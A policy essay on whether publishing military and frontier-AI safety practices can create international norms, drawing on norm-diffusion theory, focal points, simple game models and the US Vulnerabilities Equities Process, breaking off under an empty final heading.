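# Publishing Safety Practices to Shape International AI Norms

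## What gets published, and what counts as an international norm

Governments and companies that develop risky AI systems keep internal rules for deciding which systems are safe enough to build, buy or use. Some publish those rules, in some cases hoping that others will copy them. Publishing is appealing partly because others can copy a procedure as soon as it is published, while the alternatives are slow. No international authority can order a state or a company to adopt a safety procedure, and governments have discussed AI weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules.

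The best-known examples concern two kinds of system, and the first is the autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. This definition covers a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any tank it recognises, even if a supervisor could call the attack off, but not a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank from a screen. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", in much the same way. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the meaning of the term as still unsettled. This is a problem for anyone promoting a shared rule, because two governments can promise the same restraint with different weapons in mind.

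The other kind is the frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule about frontier models therefore covers different models each year as the technology advances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares developers' safety policies and finds that they most often address three dangers: help with making biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

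### Norms, standards, soft law and binding law

An international norm is a shared expectation among states, or among companies across borders, about how an actor of a given kind should behave, whether or not it is law. This follows the definition that Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, found in general use among political scientists. Finnemore (2017) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that working out a good rule and announcing it does not create a norm, because other actors have to accept that the rule applies to them. A publisher can therefore supply the wording of a norm but cannot establish the norm alone. Finnemore's example is the US campaign against commercial cyber espionage, which began to turn into a norm only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

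One example from AI is the expectation that a company building frontier models will publish a policy on severe risks. This expectation hardly existed before 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. This looks like a moderately strong norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that norms come in degrees. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from compliance with it. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, it broke with the emerging norm against mines but also gave evidence that the norm existed, since otherwise it would have had no need to explain itself.

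A standard is a written specification of how to do something, detailed enough that an outsider can check conduct against it. Political scientists often use the word more loosely, for any idea of proper behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a standard in the stricter sense. According to the passage that METR reproduces, companies that sign the code must sort each serious risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which must lie beyond anything the model has yet reached. An auditor can check whether a company's document includes these tiers. Nearly everyone may accept the norm that developers should test for dangerous abilities without agreeing on which test is good enough. One organisation may also specify a precise test that no one else accepts, in which case its standard is not a norm.

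Soft law consists of written international commitments that are not legally binding. One example is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it say they "will" carry out its measures, but no court can make them do so. Finnemore notes that such texts appeal to Washington because a political agreement needs no Senate ratification and many Western officials regard treaty-making as too slow for fast-moving technology.

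Binding law is a rule that courts or regulators can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53, in the wording METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, comply with it and publish it on its website. The law is binding but not international, since it is the law of one American state. The international equivalent would be a treaty, and none exists for autonomous weapons.

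Even a treaty would not show that states share the expectation written into it. Saudi Arabia is a party to the UN convention on discrimination against women, and Finnemore cites the case to show that governments sign rules they do not intend to follow. Conversely, many powerful norms have little legal standing, such as programmers' ideas of what makes software good. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that many international norms, including women's suffrage, began as domestic ones and spread because particular people and organisations promoted them. Anyone who publishes a national or company rule in the hope that others will imitate it is relying on the same process.

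### Four depths of disclosure

"Publishing our safety practices" can mean publishing a one-page statement of good intentions or a file of case records. A hypothetical defence ministry, for example, must approve armed drones before its forces may use them. Its review procedure consists of the steps, the officials who decide and the criteria for approval. The ministry can disclose this procedure to outsiders at four levels of detail.

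| Depth | What the ministry publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Humans remain responsible for every use of force. | Quote the sentence back at the ministry. |
| Procedures | The chief of staff, the head of procurement and the chief legal adviser must all sign, once before purchase and again before deployment. | Set up the same committee at home. |
| Decision criteria | The drone must turn back after two minutes without contact, and may mistake a civilian truck for a military one in at most one of 1,000 test runs. | Run the same test on another drone, or argue that the limit is too lax. |
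| Records of decisions | In May the ministry refused a model that had attacked tractors in four of 1,000 runs. In October it approved a corrected version. | Check whether the ministry obeys its own criteria. |

The step from principles to procedures matters for norm-setting. Finnemore notes that a norm ties particular actors to particular behaviour, whereas principles often omit or are vague about which actors should do what. She adds that governments like to negotiate over principles partly because this vagueness leaves room to fudge. If the ministry stops at the first row of the table, every other government can praise what it publishes without having to change anything.

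Publishing further down the scale gives both imitators and adversaries more to work with. An enemy who has read the two-minute rule knows how long to jam the radio link. A publisher also doesn't have to go down the scale in order. The ministry could announce that it has approved a certain drone but keep its criteria secret, and outsiders would then know about the decision but have no way to judge it.

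Real documents differ in depth. The Pentagon's weapons policy reaches the third level. It names the officials who must approve a system and lists what they must verify, although much of the list relies on words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" where the invented ministry uses numbers. It records no decisions on actual weapons. The Political Declaration mostly states principles. Its endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement it, and each government decides what is appropriate.

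### Three reasons to publish

The drone ministry might put its procedure and criteria online for several reasons. It may want to inform the public, so that voters and members of parliament know who is responsible for the drones. It may want to reassure a rival. If a neighbour across a tense border reads that the drones turn back when they lose contact, it has less reason to fear that a stray one is the start of an attack. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure because it reduces mistrust and the risk of accidental conflict. Or the ministry may want other ministries to adopt the same rule for their own drones.

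Publishing a safety practice sets a norm only if some other government comes to expect the behaviour of itself and of others. Publication can also inform citizens or reassure a rival, but neither effect is norm-setting. A rival can be thoroughly reassured and still not write such a rule for its own forces. So a well-informed press or a calmer border is not evidence that a norm has spread.

One document can serve all three purposes, and the Political Declaration comes close to doing so openly. Governments that endorse it undertake to make their commitment public, to keep discussing with one another how they develop and use military AI, and to promote the measures to the rest of the world. The Pentagon policy's stated purposes, by contrast, are entirely domestic: to set policy and assign responsibilities, to give guidelines for reducing failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and to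 create a working group. If the policy has shaped what foreign governments do, that happened because American officials promoted it or because foreign officials read it and found it useful, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

### Where governments discuss military AI

Two forums come up often in this subject, and they work by opposite rules. The older is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mainly through a group of governmental experts (Bruun, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*). The group does not meet often; UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists ten days of sessions for 2025. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

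In September 2026 the experts finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch called significantly watered down, though a record number of states by then supported negotiating binding rules. When the full membership met in Geneva that November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether it would be binding.

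The newer forum is REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. HCSS (2026), a research centre in The Hague, describes it as a platform for governments, industry, academics and civil society. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse. No state can veto these documents, but more states have recently declined to endorse them.

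RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 document and more than 60 the 2024 one. China and the United States both backed the first, only the United States backed the second, and neither backed the third, issued at the Spanish summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 states at that summit signed at once. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The declaration commits signatories to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", a proviso broad enough to permit almost any refusal to disclose.

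### The three main cases

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, and reissued it in January 2023. The current version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive's formal audience is the department itself, especially the armed services that design and buy weapons. But the department cleared the full text for public release and keeps it on an open website, where any foreign ministry can read it.

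The United States launched the Political Declaration a few weeks after that reissue. It is separate from the REAIM documents, although the subjects overlap. The Political Declaration was intended for other governments from the start, since it sets out measures for "States" in general, and a government joins by endorsing them.

The third case is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Their readers include customers, the public, competitors deciding what to promise, and legislators deciding what to require.

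In all three cases, somebody had to decide whether to release a document that could have stayed internal or unwritten. That decision depends on when publication gives the publisher influence over what other governments or companies do, and on how much secrecy and freedom of action the publisher gives up.

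## Deciding whether publication can change what others do

Nobody abroad is obliged to adopt a published safety practice, but it can become someone else's rule, usually by one of five routes. Officials drafting their own rule may copy the text. Actors who want to coordinate may settle on it as the obvious candidate. A rival may feel safe enough to show the same restraint. Campaigners may use the document to shame those who have published nothing. A large market or a regulator may make the practice a condition of access. People adopt the practice for a different reason in each case, so a document that reassures a rival may not help officials drafting a rule.

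### A ready text for drafters

An official told to write a policy on autonomous weapons may face a deadline without any engineers to help. If another ministry has already published a list of who must sign off and what they must check, the official can start from that. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about how European rules spread, Bradford (2021) says that foreign governments use EU law as a template partly because it is precise, detailed and available in several languages. Countries with less experienced administrations can in effect leave the drafting to the EU. A one-page statement of principles helps such a country much less, because its officials would still have to invent the procedure.

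A practice that one ministry has copied is not yet a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in a norm's life cycle, and many norms never get past the first. In that stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a critical mass of states to accept a new rule of behaviour. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker and one such entrepreneur, helped to found what became the Red Cross after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and promoted its cause through the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, the cascade, states adopt the norm quickly because other states have done so, often without any pressure at home. In the third, internalisation, hardly anyone debates the norm any more. Few people now ask, for example, whether medics should have immunity in war.

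Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. After more than eighty years of campaigning, twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, had given women the vote by 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

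Roughly 64 states, a third of today's 193 UN members, endorsed the REAIM document of 2024, yet no cascade followed. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, under which a third is necessary but not sufficient. Endorsing a list of principles is also much easier than changing who may vote. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because it can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. France and Britain produced land mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may well have contributed to the cascade.

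A norm's emergence stage depends on persuasion, so a ministry that posts its procedure online but sends nobody abroad to explain it has left out the most important step.

### An obvious point to agree on

Some actors already want a common rule and would accept any of several. They only need to know which one the others will choose. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls the option they converge on a focal point. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store must each guess where the other will go. A sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth solves this problem, even if the booth isn't the best place to meet, as long as each expects the other to go there.

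Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on small informal groups and found that people often settled on the obvious answer even when it favoured the other player. In one game, two players who could not talk had to name the same side of a coin. If both said heads, player A won $3 and player B won $2. Tails reversed the prizes, and a mismatch paid nothing. Sixteen of the 22 people playing A chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing B, who would have earned more from tails. In another game, two players had to pick the same one of five letters, and one of them had proposed R just before they lost contact. The other player could win only $2 with R, compared with $5 with L, but eight of the nine people in that position wrote R.

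These results are the theoretical case for publishing early. The first specific proposal can win because no alternative is better known, and its author then gets favorable terms. Schelling saw a similar effect in negotiations where people can talk freely. He suggests that fact-finding reports influence bargainers less by presenting facts than by making a specific suggestion where there was none.

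The theory also limits what the text can usefully contain, because a focal rule has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not just degree. The armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other, and Schelling argues that "no gas" worked as a tacit agreement because it was simple. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. By this reasoning, a promise that a human will take every decision to launch a nuclear weapon is a good candidate for a focal point, but a promise of "appropriate" testing is a poor one because two ministries could both keep it while testing in very different ways.

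### Reassuring a rival

Two armed rivals may both prefer careful testing and still skip it, because each fears that the other will deploy first. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. It examines confidence-building measures as one possible remedy.

The United States and the Soviet Union developed such measures after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972. These agreements did not require either side to give up weapons, and they served a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. Later measures have had mixed results. Those between India and China did not prevent fighting on their Himalayan border in 2020, but CNAS thinks they probably reduced deaths, because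 both sides generally kept to agreements not to use firearms.

A government can also act alone. It could publish how it tests military AI without revealing what its systems can do, much as the United States promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons but does not share its own. Or it could declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on. CNAS likens such a declaration to saying that one will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same to avoid a crash. CNAS (2024) still lists as an open question which unilateral declarations would be useful precursors to a full set of international rules.

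In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) examine the conditions that produced Cold War measures and conclude that similar measures are unlikely to succeed today unless governments adapt them. Governments that haven't used a new technology in combat can't be certain how it changes the implicit rules of warfare, and the three authors hope that dialogue would help them learn faster.

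There is some interest in confidence-building measures on the Chinese side. In *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, Ge urges Beijing to pursue them with Washington, which is notable advice from an officer of the People's Liberation Army. But Ge stresses private channels and roughly equal concessions, and a document that one government publishes alone offers neither. Careless wording can even make matters worse. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* advises states not to describe their systems as giving them a decisive advantage, because other states may then feel they must catch up.

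### When reassurance changes a choice

Whether a reassured rival also shows restraint depends on what it could gain by cheating. Suppose two navies are developing autonomous patrol boats. Each can show restraint, by testing its boats thoroughly before deployment, or it can rush. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes for the navy concerned.

The situation may be a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If both navies show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. A navy that shows restraint alone gets 0, and a navy that rushes gets 3 whatever the other does. If a navy believes the other will show restraint with probability *p*, its own restraint is worth 4*p* on average, so it should show restraint only if *p* is above 0.75. At a *p* of 0.6, it rushes. If the other navy then publishes its testing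 procedure and this raises *p* to 0.8, restraint becomes the better choice.

The temptation to cheat is greater in a prisoner's dilemma. Each navy gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both rush, but a navy that rushes alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the other navy shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average, while rushing yields 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is higher for every possible value of *p*.

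| Game | Belief that the other navy will show restraint | Value of restraint | Value of rushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | Rush |
| Stag hunt | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Show restraint |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | Rush |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | Rush |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rise in belief increases the advantage of rushing from 1.6 to 1.8, because a navy gains more from rushing when its rival holds back. If the publisher convinces the other navy completely and keeps its word, its payoff is 4 in the stag hunt but 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

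Even in the stag hunt, publication matters only if it raises the belief above the threshold. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing because it is still too low. The threshold can fall, though, if showing restraint alone becomes less harmful. If a navy that does so gets 2 instead of 0, perhaps because its tested boats will be ready only a few weeks later, it needs a belief of just over 0.5. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies and lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Only one is trust that others will cooperate. The other four are payoffs: what the parties gain by cooperating together, what one loses by cooperating alone, what one gains by exploiting the others, and how bad the outcome is if nobody cooperates. Publication affects trust directly but has much less effect on the payoffs.

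Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each navy would answer a single betrayal by rushing in every later round. A navy that betrays the other then gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint is worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one half. A published standard helps because both sides can tell what counts as a betrayal. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round, giving companies less reason to cooperate.

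Real rivals may move from one game to the other. CNAS argues that a military gives up little by testing thoroughly in peacetime, since it wants weapons that work. This resembles the stag hunt. In wartime, delaying a weapon to test it may lead to deaths. Before the First World War, prize law governed attacks on ships at sea, but a submarine could not obey it without surfacing and exposing itself to attack. The incentive to break the rules was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

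### Shaming those who have published nothing

Shaming changes the payoffs. If lost reputation reduced a navy's payoff from rushing in the prisoner's dilemma by 2.5, that payoff would be 2.5 against a restrained rival and −1.5 against a rushing one. The payoffs from restraint would be 3 and 0, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Finnemore and Sikkink regard socialisation as the main force behind a norm cascade. Diplomats praise states that conform and censure those that do not, while campaigners monitor how states behave. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the rules, collected information about violations and publicised them. Governments give in to such pressure partly because they want to belong and be well thought of, and partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say about them.

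Publishing a safety practice helps critics of secrecy by showing that disclosure is possible. A ministry can plausibly call secrecy unavoidable until a comparable ministry publishes its testing procedure. After that, journalists and opposition politicians can ask why their own ministry has not. This shaming should work better once most ministries have published, because when only one has, silence is still normal and causes little embarrassment.

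AI companies also have to consider their customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* observes that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't reward the safer product. Published practices give buyers something to compare, although a well-written policy is weak evidence of a safe model.

Shaming is an unreliable way to spread good practice, since a company embarrassed at having published nothing can publish something vague. Shaming also works only if the target cares what its critics think. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research that found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because Japan felt insecure about its international political leadership. Publishing also carries risks for the publisher. CNAS warns that a state that proclaims AI ethics while using AI for internal repression damages its own credibility and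 may weaken the norm.

### A condition of market access

A company may dislike a rule and still follow it everywhere because it wants to sell in the place that made the rule. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism the Brussels effect, after the EU's headquarters, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and developed the theory in *Exporting Standards* (2014). A jurisdiction can spread its rules this way if it has a large consumer market, capable regulators and the political will to be strict. The rules must also apply to something that mostly stays put, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can move to a laxer country.

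The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that a company finds it easier to follow one rule everywhere than to run separate versions of its business. A merger of two global companies is the clearest case, since they can't merge in one country and remain separate in another. When all the conditions hold, companies apply the strict rule worldwide even if other governments keep laxer laws, which is called the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect may follow if exporters that already comply press their own governments to impose the same rule on domestic competitors.

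Frontier AI seems to meet the non-divisibility condition in part. A developer that has to assess a model for severe risks before selling it in Europe has already done the work for the same model elsewhere. But it could add costly safeguards only in Europe, or release the model there later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so strict national rules might lead countries to compete for them by offering lax ones. Bradford's theory suggests that relocating would not free a company from the rules of the markets it sells in, because its customers would stay where they are.

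Publication plays a supporting role on this route. Regulators can learn from a company's published practices what at least one developer can manage, then require it of the rest. The theory applies less to weapons, because a military does not need access to a rival's consumer market to deploy a drone. A large arms buyer could still require foreign suppliers to follow its testing rules.

### Conditions that favour influence

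A publisher has the best chance of changing what others do while a field is new and unsettled. Where several detailed rules already compete, another may add what Schelling calls "noise". In one of his puzzles, two people had to split a tax bill without talking, and most players divided it in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players fell back on equal shares.

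Publication can come too early, though. CNAS recalls that governments around 1900 correctly foresaw the dangers of air-delivered weapons and poison gas, but often wrote rules that did not suit the forms these weapons later took. A text about who must approve a weapon and how it must be tested will probably stay useful longer than one that describes the weapon.

Publication is also more likely to influence others if they already watch the publisher. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread from states that others see as successful and desirable models. Military strength is only one source of prominence. The conquerors of Greece and China adopted the norms of the people they had defeated. For a policy on autonomous weapons, experience of building and testing them probably matters as much as general prestige, since foreign officials would be reading the policy for practical advice.

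Published practices can change what other governments do only if those governments have the resources to adopt them. Any government can imitate the imaginary drone ministry's rule about who must sign. Running 1,000 tests on every model takes test ranges, engineers and money, so a poorer country may praise the testing rule without adopting it. Clear and specific norms tend to be more effective than ambiguous ones, so making the text vaguer would not solve this problem. A publisher could instead set out the steps that need few resources so that they work without the rest.

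Reassurance depends on a shared interest in avoiding accidents. CNAS says trust is hard to build in cyberspace because the United States, China and Russia lack clearly shared interests. Even where rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents, it may be incomplete, because a rival that learns to test its weapons properly is less likely to start a war by accident but will also have weapons that work better. CNAS leaves governments to weigh the two dangers. A shared interest matters much less for market access, since companies comply to make sales.

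Finally, the publisher needs a forum ready to take up the text. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that anyone promoting an international norm needs an organisation to work through, and that the norm becomes clearer once an organisation writes it into its rules. The organisation also shapes the norm's content. World Bank economists, for instance, resisted norms about basic human needs because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits.

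Military AI norms can collect endorsements faster at the REAIM summits, where no state has a veto, than at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the states that matter most may stay away from REAIM. A forum can help a norm spread, but norms can also spread without one. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, as in regions that had no such body.

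### Power or publication?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that publication does little, because others adopt a powerful state's text out of dependence on that state. It could have got the same result by sending the text privately to each capital. Some of the theorists' own examples support this view. When governments negotiated their contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, they settled on 1 per cent of gross national product. Schelling uses the case to show the pull of a simple formula, but acknowledges that the United States also preferred that formula. The Brussels effect likewise requires a market that few jurisdictions have. Bradford also discusses Daniel Drezner's argument that regulations converge when the great powers agree and diverge when they do not.

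The history of norms contradicts the strongest version of this view. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first states to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The ban on land mines spread although the United States refused to join the treaty. But neither norm began with a government publishing its internal procedures, so these cases show only that a norm can spread without the strongest states adopting it first.

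A better reply is that power alone does not produce the wording of a rule. Bradford notes that the United States also has a large consumer market and capable regulators, yet has had less influence over global rules because it has not pursued the strictest ones. Schelling argues that a conspicuous proposal can itself give one side bargaining power. In another of his puzzles, one person had lost $16, another had found it, and they had to agree on a reward without talking. A respected mediator with no authority over either suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen players wrote down those figures.

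REAIM's record partly supports both sides. Endorsements fell in 2026, when the United States stayed out, as the sceptic would predict. But 45 governments signed without an American or Chinese example to follow.

Power probably matters most for the critical states. A small country could write the world's most widely copied testing procedure and still not restrain the few militaries that build the most advanced weapons. An investigator would have to trace who copied which words, and under what pressure, to tell influence from power in a given case.

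## Setting tests of success: lessons from cyber and space policy

Suppose the imaginary drone ministry publishes its approval procedure in May, and a neighbouring ministry announces a similar one in December. Officials in the first ministry will probably credit their own example, which will be hard to disprove. But the neighbour may have followed the same procedure in private for years, or both ministries may have reacted to the same accident the previous winter or hired the same consultants. Officials rarely record which foreign documents they used while drafting. They also have reasons to misreport foreign influence, such as politeness towards an ally or embarrassment at having followed a rival.

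Six tests make a claim of influence easier to check.

| Test | Question | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did the publication come before the other actor's rule? | The rule has another origin. |
| Wording | Does distinctive language, or an unusual step, reappear? | Two bodies may have solved the same problem separately. |
| Route | Can an outsider trace the people, meetings or drafts that carried the text across? | The resemblance may be a coincidence. |
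| Reach | Do the adopters include actors outside the publisher's allies? | The rule has spread only among governments that already work together. |
| Conduct | Did the adopters change what they do as well as what they write? | The rule may exist only on paper. |
| Counterfactual | Would the rule probably have been missing without the publication, with no common source to explain it? | The publisher could have stayed silent and got the same result. |

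The tests differ in what they show. Every later rule passes on order, so a pass there proves very little. Passing on both wording and route is good evidence that the text spread. Reach and conduct measure how much that spread mattered, since a text may influence only an ally, and a ministry may copy a procedure and then ignore it. The counterfactual is the hardest test to settle because nobody can rerun history. The best available evidence is usually what the adopter was already doing before the publication.

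Two American examples from outside AI show how the tests work. The government published a procedure in one and made a one-sentence promise in the other.

### Software flaws: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies look for zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An agency can report a flaw so that the maker can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into a terrorist's computer, for example. If the agency keeps it secret, criminals or foreign spies may find the same flaw in the meantime. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw. "Equities" here means the interests that different departments have in the flaw.

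The White House published the charter of this process on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) attributes the release to criticism of the government after major cyberattacks allegedly exploited flaws it had kept secret. The charter names the departments on the deciding board and lists the criteria they must weigh, but decisions on particular flaws stay classified.

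In *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained that the government published the charter to give the American people confidence in the process. He did not offer it as a model for other countries, and he predicted that adversaries would certainly not end their own programmes to find and exploit flaws. Any norm the charter set abroad was largely a side effect.

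The order test is hard to apply here because the process became public in stages. *The Future of Vulnerabilities Equities Processes Around the World* (Herpig and Schwartz, 2019) traces it to an internal discussion at the National Security Agency (NSA) in the early 2000s. The Obama administration revived it across the government after Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2014, amid rumours that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed, a White House official described the process in a blog post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then obtained redacted documents through a freedom of information request. They included the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), a formerly secret policy that already used the name "Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process". A foreign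 official could therefore have copied the general idea well before 2017.

Britain is the most promising case of imitation. GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, first published its "Equities Process" on 29 November 2018, a year and two weeks after the American release. But Robert Hannigan, a former GCHQ director, told The Cipher Brief just after the American release that Britain already had such a process, run inside GCHQ, and that the staff who examined flaws discussed them with NSA colleagues. The American charter therefore can't have created the British procedure, though it may have influenced the decision to publish it.

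The two procedures also differ in design. In the American one, the White House brings together several departments, including State and Commerce, which have no role in spying. In Britain, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, a technical panel, GCHQ's Equity Board and an oversight committee make the decisions and review each one within twelve months. The shared word "equities" is weak evidence of copying from the charter, since the two agencies' staff were already working together.

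Other close allies followed a similar pattern. Australia released its principles in March 2019, which SecurityWeek described as one page of text and two diagrams. Like the American policy, they default to telling the software's maker about a flaw. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate's *Responsible release principles* also state that the agency had been doing this "for many years". In 2017, Canada's signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), called its own process "longstanding" but gave few details, CyberScoop reported. It has since published *CSE's Equities Management Framework*, which also borrows the American vocabulary but not the American presumption of disclosure. By default, Canadian analysts take time to assess a new flaw carefully.

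The clearest textual borrowing is in a non-governmental document, *Norm Package Singapore*, published in November 2018 by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts. It proposed that every state create a transparent process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, with a presumption in favour of disclosure. Joyce had written a year earlier of preserving "some select capability" against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go "undiscovered and unchecked". *Norm Package Singapore* reports that states want to keep "some select capabilities", or else "extremely capable malicious actors would go undiscovered and unchecked". Such similar wording is unlikely to have been written independently. The commission also cited the new American process as an example, and a former US State Department cyber coordinator, Christopher Painter, presented the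 proposal, according to Digital Watch's *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework*.

The commission therefore passes the tests of order, wording and route. It kept the proposal in its 2019 final report. But it could not bind any state, and influencing a group of experts is only a step towards a norm among governments.

The American charter also informed German work on a similar process. Soon after its release, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) urged other countries to follow the American example. A group of German and American experts then drafted a model process, and Herpig (2018), in *Governmental Vulnerability Assessment and Management*, credited the charter with setting a new bar for transparency. German officials attended a Carnegie conference to gather ideas, and the responsible ministry exchanged information with Herpig's think tank. In January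 2019 Herpig and Schwartz reported that Germany had no process but was developing one, and they expected it to publish most or all of it. This is roughly how publication is meant to spread a practice. Herpig and Schwartz also noted that smaller states can study a public process without arranging classified meetings, which is an advantage over sending it privately to each government. Both had a stake in this account. Schwartz had worked on cybersecurity in the Obama White House and had called for the process to be more open.

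### China's rules on reporting flaws

The charter does badly on reach. Britain, Australia and Canada all belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance that also includes the United States and New Zealand. The most important later rule from outside the alliance came from China, and it took the opposite approach.

Three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software flaws on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the duties they impose. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If it refuses to correct a breach, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone overseas except the product's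 maker. The listed duties fall on companies, researchers and other private actors, and none requires the state to weigh disclosure against secrecy. By contrast, the American charter governs what officials do with flaws the government already has.

The ministry passes the reports to China's national computer emergency centre, as Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that China's intelligence service exploits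 flaws submitted to the government.

China passes the order test because it acted more than three years after the charter, but it fails the other tests. Its rules have domestic origins. A 2019 draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), was already based on the country's own Cybersecurity Law and National Security Law. Cary and Del Rosso say the official effort to collect more flaws began in 2017, when the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests.

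### Did anyone handle flaws differently?

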